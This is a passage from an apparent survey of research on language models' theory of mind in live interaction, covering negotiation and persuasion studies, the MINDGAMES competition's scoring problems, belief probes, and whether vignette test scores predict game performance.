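
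Ines can find the better deal only if she has some idea of Omar's weights. He may tell her truthfully that he wants her in the office and wants her to start soon, without saying which matters more. If she assumes his weights match hers, she will think the trade gives him only 30 points, expect him to refuse, and suggest meeting halfway. She could find out more by asking, or by noticing that he gives up office days easily but argues over every week of the start date.

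A researcher who has set the weights can check both what Ines believes about Omar and how good their deal is. A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The trade is Pareto optimal, but the halfway deal is not.

### Mind or Message?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, ran a larger version of this test. Each negotiation had five issues with five possible outcomes each, for 3,125 possible deals, and a program calculated the value of every deal. Two issues allowed trades like the one between Ines and Omar. A third mattered equally to both sides, who wanted opposite outcomes, and a fourth mattered little to either. On the fifth, the compatible issue, both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice that they agreed.

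Li and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios about job offers and supplier contracts and had two unnamed families of language models negotiate against each other. They ran each scenario with the models in both seating arrangements and under two sets of instructions, for a total of 160 negotiations. Agents had to describe their priorities truthfully in the honest condition but could misrepresent them in the strategic condition.

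The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. Only one of the 154 deals was Pareto optimal, and the average deal wasted 20.5% of the available value. In 76.6% of deals, the agents missed the best outcome on the compatible issue. The Pareto and compatible-issue measures are strict, since an outcome one step away from the best counts as a miss, so a comparison with chance is more informative. A deal picked at random from those that both sides would accept wastes 24.1% of the value and misses the best outcome on the compatible issue 75.2% of the time. The agents therefore wasted only slightly less value than chance and did no better on the compatible issue. Deception wasn't the main reason, because agents wasted almost as much value in the honest condition (19.5%) as in the strategic one (21.6%).

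To find out what an agent could tell about its partner, Li and colleagues gave a language model the finished transcript and the agent's own point table, and addressed the model as the negotiator. They asked for the partner's top priority, a full ranking and weights for the five issues, any compatible issues, and the lowest total the partner would accept. They compared the answers with the partner's real point table. One model answered all the questions, so at least half the answers came from a model that had not done the negotiating.

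The model named the partner's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five issues. The two sides always had different top priorities, so the model could never have been right by assuming that the partner shared its own. It had evidently learned something from the conversation, but it recognised the compatible issue only 36.9% of the time and was almost as confident when it was wrong about the top priority as when it was right.

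Li and colleagues then tested for projection, the assumption that others want what you want. They gave the model the role of an outside analyst with its own stake and changed only its private point table. The model correctly named the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched the partner's, and 51.6% when its table was the inverse. The transcript was identical, so the 15-point difference must come from the model's own assigned preferences. Rewriting the partner's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior did not change it.

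They conclude that agents assume the partner's preferences match their own when the evidence leaves the answer open. That fits the agents' estimates of the partner's priorities, but not their estimates of the lowest total the partner would accept. Both sides' limit was 30% of the maximum, so an agent that assumed its partner had the same limit should have been close. The estimates were off by 22.9 points on average.

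A second-order question gives the best evidence on whether the agents inferred preferences or repeated what their partners had said. It asked each agent what its partner believed the agent's top priority was. The answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although those beliefs were right only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the agents track the conversation much better than they track what the partner is thinking, even when the partner is mistaken.

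The published figures support a more limited version of this. The second-order answers also named the agent's true top priority 68.8% of the time. Together, the three percentages imply that the answers matched the partner's belief at least 90% of the time when that belief was right, but only 44% to 54% of the time when it was wrong, which is still well above chance. However, the same model supplied both the agent's answer and the partner's, so some of the agreement may come from it reading the same transcript the same way twice.

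A better test would compare the two disclosure conditions, because an agent that only repeats what it hears should identify the priorities of honest partners correctly but not those of partners who misrepresent them.

### Asking before telling

Ines could have asked Omar which issue mattered more to him. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a persuasion task in which asking is essential. The task is called MindGames, but it is different from the competition of the same name mentioned under Codenames.

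A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for instance on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the target knows five of them. In one example, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target, who dislikes fast development, initially prefers C. The target will switch to A if it learns that A slows development and C speeds it up. But if it also learns that B slows development and raises public trust, it will choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal only some of the four effects the target doesn't know.

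The target is a scripted program that always picks the best proposal given its values and what it knows. It accepts whatever the persuader tells it, answers questions truthfully and never volunteers information. The persuader can see the target's values and knowledge in the "revealed" condition but has to ask about them in the "hidden" condition.

Moore and colleagues tested 124 people and several models, focusing on o1-preview, a model from September 2024. In the revealed condition, o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people in 22%. In the hidden condition, people succeeded in 29% of games and o1-preview in about 18%, which was not significantly better than the 10% that Moore and colleagues set as chance. o1-preview typically started by sharing two or three facts, whereas people usually started with questions. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of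 games, and no model did so in more than 23%.

Moore and colleagues suggest that people have a causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to choices, and that language models lack one. Some of their other results point to a narrower problem. In one variant, the model had to state on each turn whether it was disclosing a fact or asking a question. There, o1-preview won 80% of 20 hidden games, so it could collect and use the information once it was reminded that it could ask. Models without reasoning training also asked more questions in the variants, but they didn't win more often.

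The human participants' advantage may partly come from a habit of asking questions, since they asked about everything roughly as often when the answers were already on their screens. They also did no better when they were shown the target's mental state, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many didn't fully read or understand the instructions.

Newer models also seem to ask too little. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended SOTOPIA to groups of three to five agents who can speak publicly or send private messages. In one of the 160 scenarios, a manager, a human resources officer and a finance officer plan layoffs, and the human resources officer must not reveal which employee is on protected leave. The main score combines how well agents share the right facts, ask the right people, get information quickly and keep secrets. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.62 out of 1. Asking was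 the weakest skill for every model, and in 79.8% of the failures the agent never asked.

Those failures don't always matter, because an agent has less reason to ask when its colleagues volunteer information, which the asking score doesn't count. GPT-5 scored below 0.3 for asking but above 0.9 for speed, so it usually got what it needed in the opening rounds anyway.

YS and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with a running record of what each of its colleagues knew and wanted, which raised its overall score from 0.15 to 0.40. A record of the same length about its own plans raised the score to 0.33, so most of the gain came from keeping organised notes of either kind. The notes about others helped GPT-4o share the right facts and keep secrets, but it asked better questions with the notes about its own plans (0.33 compared with 0.27).

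### Instructions that leave something out

An assistant usually has the same goal as the person it is helping, but that person may not say everything the assistant needs to know. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tests this in a grid world where a person wants to reach a gem behind locked doors. The assistant watches the person move, receives one instruction, and then plans which keys to fetch or doors to open.

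In one scenario, the person walks up to a red door and says, "Give me a red key for this door?" A second red door stands between the first and the gem, and each key opens only one door. A literal helper would bring one key and leave the person stuck, while a good one would work out where the person is going and bring two. Of the 20 instructions, eight are clear, six leave out something necessary, and six have more than one plausible meaning.

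Saad and colleagues gave 52 people and three models the same explanation of the task with two worked problems. They also tested the models with a longer prompt containing seven examples of the required reasoning and an instruction to infer which gem the person wanted. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each identified the person's goal.

| | Same information as people | Longer prompt |
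|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | – |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 80 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 30 |

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 perform comparably to people with the longer prompt. But GPT-4o's score of 85% comes from only 20 scenarios, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%, so it could be substantially better or worse than people. The people also didn't get the extra examples, and on equal terms GPT-4o did significantly worse than they did. The longer prompt also included a reminder to look for an unstated goal, which an assistant would normally have to remember to do without being told.

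Some errors had little to do with reasoning about the other person's mind. In the scenario with two red doors, DeepSeek-R1 fetched one key and wrongly claimed that walls blocked the way to the other. The task also involves no real dialogue, because the agent answers once and the simulated person never replies. A human assistant who wasn't sure which key to bring would often ask.

### When the partner is another model

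Most of these conversations take place between language models, and some researchers have a single model write every part. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) found in *Is this the real life?* that models do better this way than when separate agents each have only their own information. A model that writes both Ines's and Omar's lines already has his weights, so it can have her propose the right trade without first discovering them.

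Giving each agent its own private information solves that problem, but two copies of one model still share habits. If both tend to suggest meeting halfway, they will agree quickly and predict each other's offers well without either learning the other's preferences. YS and colleagues used the same model for every agent in a conversation, so their scores don't measure how well an agent would understand a colleague who communicates differently. Cross-play, which exposed the private codes of Hanabi agents, is a useful check here too.

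A weaker partner can also make an agent look worse than it is. In one SOTOPIA conversation, GPT-4 tried to find out whether it and its partner, Llama-2, had a friend in common. Llama-2 didn't answer GPT-4's question, even after GPT-4 pointed this out, and both agents failed. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker partners generally lowered the scores of the models they talked to.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of partner matters. The researchers repeated the MindGames task with o3, then replaced the scripted target with people. Some played a role with assigned values, and others chose according to their own. The table gives the persuaders' success rates in the hidden condition.

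| Target | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | 29% | 6% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% |

People clearly outperformed o3 at persuading the scripted program. o3 scored higher than people in both comparisons with human targets, but neither difference was statistically significant. With the role-playing targets, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same disclosures would have persuaded the scripted program in 2% of those games.

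Human targets made the task easier than the program did. Some volunteered what they cared about, such as by asking which option was best for the environment. When two options seemed equally good to them, they could go along with the persuader, whereas the program always kept its first choice. Testing with people, as Gong and colleagues did in their trials of theory-of-mind training, avoids the tendencies that two copies of the same model share. But a cooperative person will often supply information that the agent should have asked for.

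## What a game score measures

Players in the games described so far could often win without theory of mind, for example by using a shared code in Hanabi or ruling out impossible combinations in Avalon. The MINDGAMES competition, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, shows how much this can matter. 76 teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games. The organisers then checked what the rankings reflected, and *MINDGAMES*, the paper they and the teams published in May 2026, concludes that some of the four games gave much more meaningful rankings than others.

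### Four games and one rating

In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 20 units among three fields in each of nine rounds. The player with more units in a field takes it, and a player who takes two fields wins the round. A division of 7-7-6 loses to 8-8-4, which loses to 9-2-9. No division is always best, so it helps to predict the opponent's.

The prisoner's dilemma had three players and five rounds. In each round, the players chatted and then chose separately for each opponent whether to cooperate or defect. If two players cooperated with each other, they got 3 points each, and if both defected, they got 1 each. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The player with the highest total won.

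The third game was Codenames, with two teams of two. The fourth was Secret Mafia, which has six players. Two are Mafia members, who know each other's role, and the village side has a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers. The Mafia choose a victim each night, and the doctor can try to protect someone. Each day, the survivors talk and vote one player out. The village wins by removing both Mafia members, and the Mafia win once they are at least half of the survivors.

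Teams could test and revise their agents on an open ladder for three months before a final stage with new ratings. One division was for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other allowed any model.

The rating system, TrueSkill, represents each agent's skill as a normal distribution with an initial mean of 25 and standard deviation of 25/3. A surprising result changes the rating more than an expected one, so beating a much weaker opponent should add little. On the open ladder, however, agents still raised their ratings by repeatedly beating weak opponents that the organisers kept online. For the final stage, the organisers fixed those opponents' ratings and matched the teams' agents mainly with each other.

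Ratings also depend on who else is playing. The best Mafia entry in the unlimited division won 82.7% of its games and had a rating of 13.9, while the best small-model entry won 73.1% and had a rating of 27.2.

### Illegal moves

TrueSkill uses only the result of a game, so a win by clever deduction counts the same as a win by forfeit. The forfeit rate depends on how each game handles invalid moves. The table covers the final stage.

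| Game | Games played | Games with an error | After an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | The program replaces it with "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | One retry, then the player loses |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | An illegal clue loses the game at once |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | One retry for a vote, then the player is out; the program corrects invalid doctor and detective actions |

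The 0% for the prisoner's dilemma comes from the program's rule. Under that rule, an agent that wrote nonsense in every decision phase would have a perfect record and appear cooperative.

All 339 errors in Codenames were illegal clues, which gave away a hidden word. A codemaster who gives such a clue loses regardless of what the guesser knows. The team STARS had its agent write code to filter out illegal clues, but the agent still gave an illegal clue in 17 of its 69 games. The small-model entry from In2AI did so in 4 of 69.

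Most errors in Secret Mafia were invalid moves, but in 45 cases a player tried to protect someone who was already dead. The organisers attribute both kinds of error to agents having outdated information about the game. An agent that has lost track of who is alive is primarily failing at record-keeping, though it will also struggle to work out what the survivors believe.

### Winning because someone else failed

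The top small-model entry in Secret Mafia, by the team RLGaming, played 130 games. It made an error in four of them, other players made errors in 129, and only one game had no errors. Opponents' forfeits ended 61 games, and the entry's own forfeits ended four.

RLGaming's entry won 95 games. The published tables don't show how many of these wins came from forfeits, but if all 61 forfeits counted as wins for RLGaming, it won 34 of the 65 games that nobody forfeited, or about half. *MINDGAMES* calls this an error-survival confound, because an agent can rise in the rankings by making valid moves while others fail.

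One entrant, Order of the Phoenix, seems to have caused much of the problem. The seven qualified small-model entries played 798 games between them, or about 133 different games at six players per game. Order of the Phoenix's entry played in 132 games, made errors in 111 and forfeited 43, so it was in almost every game that RLGaming's entry played. Across both divisions, 438 Mafia games had no errors, and almost all of them must have been in the unlimited division. The confound therefore undermines the small-model ranking much more than the unlimited one.

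The organisers suggest two warning signs for other competitions: more than roughly 30% of games contain an error, and the median game among those that end early stops before half its expected length. When both are present, they advise reading the ranking as a measure of robustness to other players' failures. Secret Mafia clearly met the first condition, and its interrupted games lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with a normal length of 8 to 12. Codenames also had errors in over 30% of games, but its interrupted games lasted for a larger share of their normal length, and the organisers treat its ranking as a measure of both strategy and rule-following.

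These warnings are sensible, but a low error rate for a whole game can hide a serious problem with one entrant's score. The organisers consider Colonel Blotto one of the two games with interpretable rankings. Yet Corleone's entry won 73 of its 183 Blotto games, 71 of them by forfeit. It won only two of the 112 games played to the end. Its 39.9% win rate is therefore almost no evidence of how well it predicted opponents. Its rating of 17.4 was less misleading, since beating an opponent with a poor record raises a TrueSkill rating only slightly.

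### The easier side

The Mafia role had an advantage in the competition, as the evil side often does in Avalon. The organisers measured this by comparing an agent's win rate in each role with its average over all roles. If $w_{m,r}$ is agent $m$'s win rate in role $r$ and $\bar{w}_m$ is the average of its win rates across roles, the role advantage is

$$A_{m,r} = w_{m,r} - \bar{w}_m$$

This was consistently positive for the Mafia and mostly negative for the other roles. In Codenames, the role made little difference.

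The rules of Secret Mafia explain why. Suppose the Mafia kill someone every night and the group votes out a random survivor every day. After the first night, two of the five survivors are Mafia. If the vote removes a villager, two Mafia members face two villagers and the game is over. The village therefore has to be right on the first day, with probability 2/5, and again on the second day, when one of three survivors is Mafia. It wins with probability

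$$\tfrac{2}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{15} \approx 13\%$$

and the Mafia win the other 87% without persuading anyone of anything. In RLGaming's own tests of its unlimited entry, the agent won 88% to 96% of its games as Mafia with every version of its design. As a villager, it won 16% with the simplest version and 60% with the best. The Mafia results are close to what random voting would produce, so the improvement on the village side is better evidence of skill.

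An average over roles can also change with the roles an agent is assigned by chance. An agent that wins 90% of its games as Mafia and 40% in other roles should win about 57% overall, since two of the six players are Mafia. If it happens to be Mafia in half its games, it will win 65%.

### Prepared strategies

Suppose you play five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with two opponents who always cooperate. If you cooperate with both for four rounds and defect against both in the last, you finish with 34 points and they have 27 each. To choose this plan, you only need to expect that they will probably keep cooperating. RLGaming's prompts for GPT-5 included a similar strategy of building trust early and then defecting, so a win with such a prompt partly reflects the foresight of the people who wrote it.

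Training can also supply a strategy. In2AI used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen3-8B on the competition's games, against larger models prompted to be aggressive, cooperative or unpredictable. The small-model entry won 97.9% of its 195 prisoner's dilemma games. In2AI also entered its trained model in the unlimited division, where it came first across the three games other than Mafia, ahead of GPT-5 with prompts. These results are impressive and few errors confound them, but they can't show whether the agent adjusts to each opponent or has learned a routine that beats most of them. RLGaming found that its own trained agents had fitted their Blotto play to particular opponents' habits.

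Some good players weren't language models. Another team trained a network of 6.8 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Qwen3-8B, using language models only as teachers. The team reported that the network won 78.4% of 1,000 Blotto games.

A low score can also result from something other than poor theory of mind. Several teams found that their models tended to avoid lying when playing as Mafia. Such an agent might lose even if it correctly infers what the villagers believe.

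### What scaffolds added

Many teams gave their agents a scaffold, meaning extra prompts, memory or modules to help them play. For Secret Mafia, RLGaming built a layer that summarised what each player had said and guessed each one's role in a line, which is roughly the record a thoughtful player would keep.

| Version of RLGaming's small Mafia agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 21.7% |
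| With improved prompts | 25.0% |
| With the memory-and-deduction layer added | 16.7% |
| After training on a stronger model's games | 45.0% |

RLGaming concluded that the layer adds complexity that an untrained model can't use. The four percentages all fit samples of 60 games. If that was the sample size, the drop from 25.0% to 16.7% is a difference of five games and could easily be due to chance, but the rise to 45.0% is much too large for that. RLGaming didn't report a version with training but no memory, so the training might have helped just as much without the layer.

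A second team, Tungsten, also found that a memory feature made its untrained model play worse, which makes RLGaming's explanation more believable. Tungsten had more success with a simpler change. Its basic Mafia agents often revealed their roles in public messages, so the team gave the model a private space for reasoning and had a program post only the public part of its output.

Scaffolds helped some larger models a great deal. One research team split GPT-5-mini's work between two agents. The first estimated each player's probable role from the talk and the votes, and the second chose what to say and do. Together they won 70.0% of their games, compared with 15.0% for a single agent with minimal prompts. The combined system may well deserve credit for theory of mind, but its designers made it consider every player's role on every turn. The score doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini would have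 done this by itself.

### Asking the players what they believe

A belief probe, which is a direct question about the belief, avoids some of these problems. Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) were early to use such probes during play, in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*. Three agents searched five rooms for bombs and had to cut coloured wires in the right order. Each agent saw only its own room and had only two of the three wire cutters. Its teammates didn't learn what it had done unless it told them.

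After every action, the researchers asked the agent what it and its teammates knew about the result. If Alpha had just looked around Room 5, the researchers might ask whether Charlie knew what was in it, or whether Charlie knew that Alpha knew. Human annotators decided the right answers by checking whether the teammate had been present, had visited the room before or had received a message about it.

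| Team | Score out of 90 | Rounds taken | Own knowledge | What a teammate knows | What a teammate thinks the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43 | 30.0 | 79.0% | 41.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 with notes | 90 | 12.3 | 97.2% | 80.1% | 69.4% |

Both GPT-4 teams got the maximum score, so the score alone can't distinguish them. They differed clearly on the probes and in the number of rounds, although each team played only three times.

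The notes recorded facts about the task, such as the order of a bomb's colours, but not teammates' beliefs. They still raised the agents' accuracy by 20 points on questions about what a teammate knew. Agents without notes kept only the last two rounds of history, so they may have forgotten the events that a question depended on. A wrong answer, like a lost game, can therefore result from forgetting.

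The right answer isn't always clear either. In one case, Alpha told the team it was moving to Room 8 but couldn't get there. Whether Charlie thinks Alpha knows what is in Room 8 depends on whether Charlie believed the message or noticed that Alpha never arrived. Li and colleagues accept that their answer key is an approximation, because it assumes that agents process information as a rational person would. They suggest comparing an agent's answer with the notes its teammate keeps.

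Asking the question may also prompt reasoning that would not have happened otherwise. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's next move before choosing its own. GPT-4 then began to alternate between its options from round 6 onwards, which improved its play. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes this method as forcing an explicit theory-of-mind step before the agent acts. This step is useful for getting a better player, but it spoils a measurement of what the player does unprompted. Even when a copy of the agent answers, it may work out more in response to the question than the agent in the game had.

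### Probing a recorded game

Researchers can also avoid disturbing the players by questioning models about finished games. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, recorded 200 games of Werewolf, in which hidden wolves play the part of the Mafia, and found 1,224 messages where one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright. They gave 40 open-weight model configurations a village player's view of the game and asked how suspicious each one was of both players. They then showed it the message and asked how far those beliefs had shifted, from −3 (towards villager) to +3 (towards wolf).

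Models that trusted the accuser became more suspicious of the accused by 0.94 points when the accuser was a villager and 0.96 when the accuser was a wolf. We should expect similar shifts from a sensible player, because a player who has mistaken a wolf for a villager has no way to treat that wolf's accusations differently. Yang and colleagues instead treat the result as a failure to consider that a trusted speaker might be wrong or lying. The results for distrusted accusers are more informative. When a distrusted wolf accused someone, the smallest models became more suspicious of the accused (0.30) and less suspicious of the wolf (−0.56), while models with at least 30 billion parameters became slightly less suspicious of the accused (−0.12) and more suspicious of the wolf (0.47).

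Every model judges the same messages, so weak opponents and lucky roles can't explain the differences between them. But the test lacks live interaction, because the models' answers don't affect the game. The second question includes the model's first answer, which may limit how much the model revises that answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but chose this design to isolate the effect of the message.

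### Beliefs that a program keeps

Another way to avoid questioning the agent is to have a program estimate what a player in its position should believe. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this in nine-player Werewolf, with the same DeepSeek model in every seat. The program updates the probability of each role after claims, votes and deaths, using only what the agent could see. The researchers can hide the estimates from the agent and compare them with its moves, or show them to the agent.

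Showing the program's estimates to every player raised the good side's win rate from 20.5% to 39.0% over 200 pairs of games, but the agents' actions matched the program's top suspect only 21% of the time. That figure is low partly because it includes the wolves. A wolf knows who the other wolves are, so its top suspect is usually a teammate, whom it has reason to protect. The match rate was 9% when only the wolves saw the estimates and 37% when only the good side did.

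The win rates are harder to explain. The good side won 25.3% of games when it alone saw the estimates, and 31.3% when only the wolves did. That difference is within the margin of error, but better deduction by the good side can't explain the whole rise to 39.0%. Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. Their baseline prompt kept the instructions about beliefs but left out the content, so it may not show how agents would play without the system.

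The program's hidden estimates don't affect the game, but they come from the program rather than the agents. An agent that votes against the program's top suspect may have misread the game, or it may have responded to something in the conversation that the program doesn't track.

### Fixed opponents and results by role

The MINDGAMES organisers' remedy is a fixed set of opponents. They chose small-model entries that had played well in the final stage and mostly avoided errors, four for Secret Mafia and three for the other games. A new agent plays 198 games against them on a set schedule, and only its own rating changes. Its rating therefore doesn't depend on which opponents it happens to draw, and it never plays against the Phoenix entry. The report on each agent lists its win rate in each role and counts its own errors and its opponents' errors separately.

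Because the opponents are fixed, a team can also train its agent to exploit their habits, as RLGaming's agents exploited the opponents they trained against. The reference agents are all small models from 2025, so a strong newer model may beat them with little reasoning about their beliefs. With only 30 Blotto games, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so an agent that wins 60% of them may be no better than its opponents.

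Reporting scores by role makes the samples even smaller. In 96 Secret Mafia games, an agent should be Mafia about 32 times and the detective about 16 times. The margin of error is about 17 percentage points for Mafia and 25 for the detective. Separating the roles keeps an easy role from inflating the average, but a good score as a villager can still come from careful record-keeping or a well-designed scaffold rather than theory of mind.

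### The same game without the guesswork

Researchers can isolate theory of mind by comparing two versions of a game that differ only in whether the player has to work out what others know or want. In Secret Mafia, they could tell the villagers who the Mafia are. If the village team still lost, it would have trouble with voting or the rules. If it won easily in this version but lost the normal one, illegal moves and bad formatting would be unlikely to explain the loss.

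EnactToM makes this kind of comparison by checking that agents could solve each task once they knew all the secrets, and MindGames does so by running its persuasion task in revealed and hidden conditions.

The comparison is less reliable if the two versions differ in other ways. The hidden version of MindGames also requires the persuader to realise that it can ask questions, and o1-preview did far better at this version when Moore and colleagues made the model choose between asking and telling on every turn.

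Matching also requires twice as many games and usually a simpler partner, such as a scripted program. Moore and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between control and realism. Their scripted target showed that o3 lacked a skill, but o3's results with that target would have poorly predicted how well it persuaded people.

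## Whether vignette scores predict performance in live interaction

Testing an agent in live play can take hundreds of games, and the score still depends on its partners, its role and other players' mistakes. Vignettes are much cheaper, and every model gets the same questions. They would be a good substitute if they had predictive validity, meaning that a model's score forecasts its performance in the setting one cares about. Someone who says that they do could mean any of three things:

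- Models with higher static scores also do better in live interaction.
- Training or prompting that raises a model's static score also makes it better at live interaction.
- A model that answers a question about someone's belief correctly also acts correctly on that belief in the same situation.

Someone choosing between two models only needs higher vignette scores to go with better play. A developer who trains a model on stories needs the training to carry over to live interaction, and someone who relies on an agent in a particular conversation needs it to use what it has worked out. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, scores could predict play even if training on stories didn't improve it, just as shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

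### Reasons to expect a link and reasons to doubt it

Static tests and live interaction require some of the same reasoning. An agent has to work out that Kailey was out of the room whether it is warning her that the dinner has moved or answering a question about her from a transcript. An agent that can't work this out when asked probably won't do so unprompted. There are exceptions, such as GPT-4.1, which solved barely half of the FANToM sets but almost never revealed a secret when it summarised a meeting.

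Models also tend to improve at many things together. A model that gets better at reading long texts accurately and following instructions should score higher on both vignettes and games, even if neither depends much on reasoning about other minds.

However, the reader of a vignette knows who saw what, while a participant in a live interaction has only its own information. Moore and colleagues call most tests of language models "predictive and spectatorial", because the model predicts or interprets people without interacting with them. *MINDGAMES* states that vignettes cannot capture the dynamics of live interaction, but this is a motivation for its arena rather than a result. An agent may also know what its partner believes but fail to use that knowledge.

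Leaked test items are another problem. A model trained on the answers scores higher without getting any better at dealing with a partner, which distorts comparisons between models. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) repeats a call for benchmarks that resist this contamination.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe the use of human tests on language models as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Construct validity is separate from predictive validity, since a vignette test could measure careful reading instead of theory of mind and still predict which models will play games well.

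### Comparing models

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, compared static scores with results in dialogue games for eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their static measure of theory of mind was the mental-state part of SimpleToM, which asks, for example, whether Mary is likely to know that there is mould in a closed can of crisps. They separately scored SimpleToM's other questions, which ask whether Mary will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay.

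The comparison used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Tau is the number of model pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. With eight models, tau has to reach roughly 0.6 to be statistically significant.

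| Game | Mental-state questions | Behaviour and judgement questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private/Shared | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Reference Game | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Wordle with a critic | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

Private/Shared is the most relevant of these games because it probes the model's beliefs during live play. The model plays a customer filling in a form with a service agent, and after each turn it is asked what the agent already knows. A tau of 0.33 means that 18 pairs of models are in the same order, 9 are in the opposite order and one is tied. In the Reference Game, one player describes one of three grids so that a partner, who may see them in a different order, can pick it out.

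Scores on the mental-state questions correlated significantly only with scores on the version of Wordle in which another player comments on the guesses. That game depends much less on what anyone else knows. Momentè and colleagues calculated dozens of these correlations, so a few could be high by chance. Instruction following predicted scores better than the mental-state questions did in all three games, partly because the game scores combine the quality of play with the share of games that a model managed to play.

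The weak results for Private/Shared and the Reference Game don't rule out a real link, because the mental-state questions may be too easy to separate these models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest of the eight models, answers 99.4% of these questions correctly. If the larger models also score close to 100%, their ranking depends on tiny differences.

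EQ-Bench, another static test, did predict play in Private/Shared. In it, a model reads a short dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels each of four emotions. The test ranked the models almost exactly as the game did (0.98). This may be evidence that some social skill matters in both. But larger models do far better at Private/Shared than smaller ones, and the study does not control for general ability. Momentè and colleagues call their comparison of abilities speculative. Their eight models also come from only four families, so they are not eight independent cases.

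### What a correlation over ten models can show

Even a fairly strong correlation means little with so few models. Suppose a researcher tests ten models and finds an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.6 between their vignette scores and their game scores. The usual way to get a confidence interval is to convert the correlation $r$ with Fisher's formula:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.6}{0.4} \approx 0.693$$

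The standard error of $z$ is $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, which is about 0.378 for ten models. The 95% interval for $z$ is therefore $0.693 \pm 1.96 \times 0.378$, or −0.048 to 1.434. Converting back gives a correlation between −0.05 and 0.89, so vignette scores could be anything from useless to excellent as a guide to play. The researcher would need about 30 models for the lower end of the correlation interval to rise above 0.3.

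General ability makes this harder. Suppose it correlates at 0.8 with vignette scores and at 0.75 with game scores. The partial correlation shows how closely the two scores $x$ and $y$ are related once we hold general ability $g$ constant:

$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}} = \frac{0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.75}{\sqrt{(1-0.64)(1-0.5625)}} = 0$$

In this case, general ability explains the whole correlation of 0.6. Vignettes would still help someone choose between models, but no more than any other test of general ability. Ten models aren't enough to establish this explanation either, because the 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from −0.66 to 0.66.

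The correlations that Liang and colleagues found in Hanabi have the same weaknesses, and they concern what the players wrote during the game, not vignettes.

### Raising the score on purpose

A researcher can avoid much of this problem by changing one model's theory of mind score and seeing whether its interaction changes too. Gong and colleagues, who published their trial in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, did this with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four techniques:

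- Foresee and Reflect is a prompt that tells the model to infer what the user wants beyond the literal question, predict follow-up questions and include anything that would help.
- Perspective Taking is a prompt that tells the model to estimate what the user knows, wants and may have misunderstood, then fit its answer to that.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers to questions about ExploreToM stories.
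- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its answers to story questions. Gong and colleagues could apply it only to Llama.

They then tested the models on nine tasks in simulated interactions. Of the seven goal-oriented tasks, five came from ChatBench, which turns exam questions on physics, moral reasoning and three levels of mathematics into conversations. The other two were writing code and editing documents with a user. The remaining two tasks, MentalChat16K and Emotional-Support-Conversation (ESC), covered counselling and emotional support, with ratings for qualities such as listening, empathy and safety.

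The table shows percentages of correct answers on Hi-ToM, a set of stories about nested beliefs, and on ChatBench, followed by average ratings for emotional support. An arrow marks a statistically significant difference from the original model.

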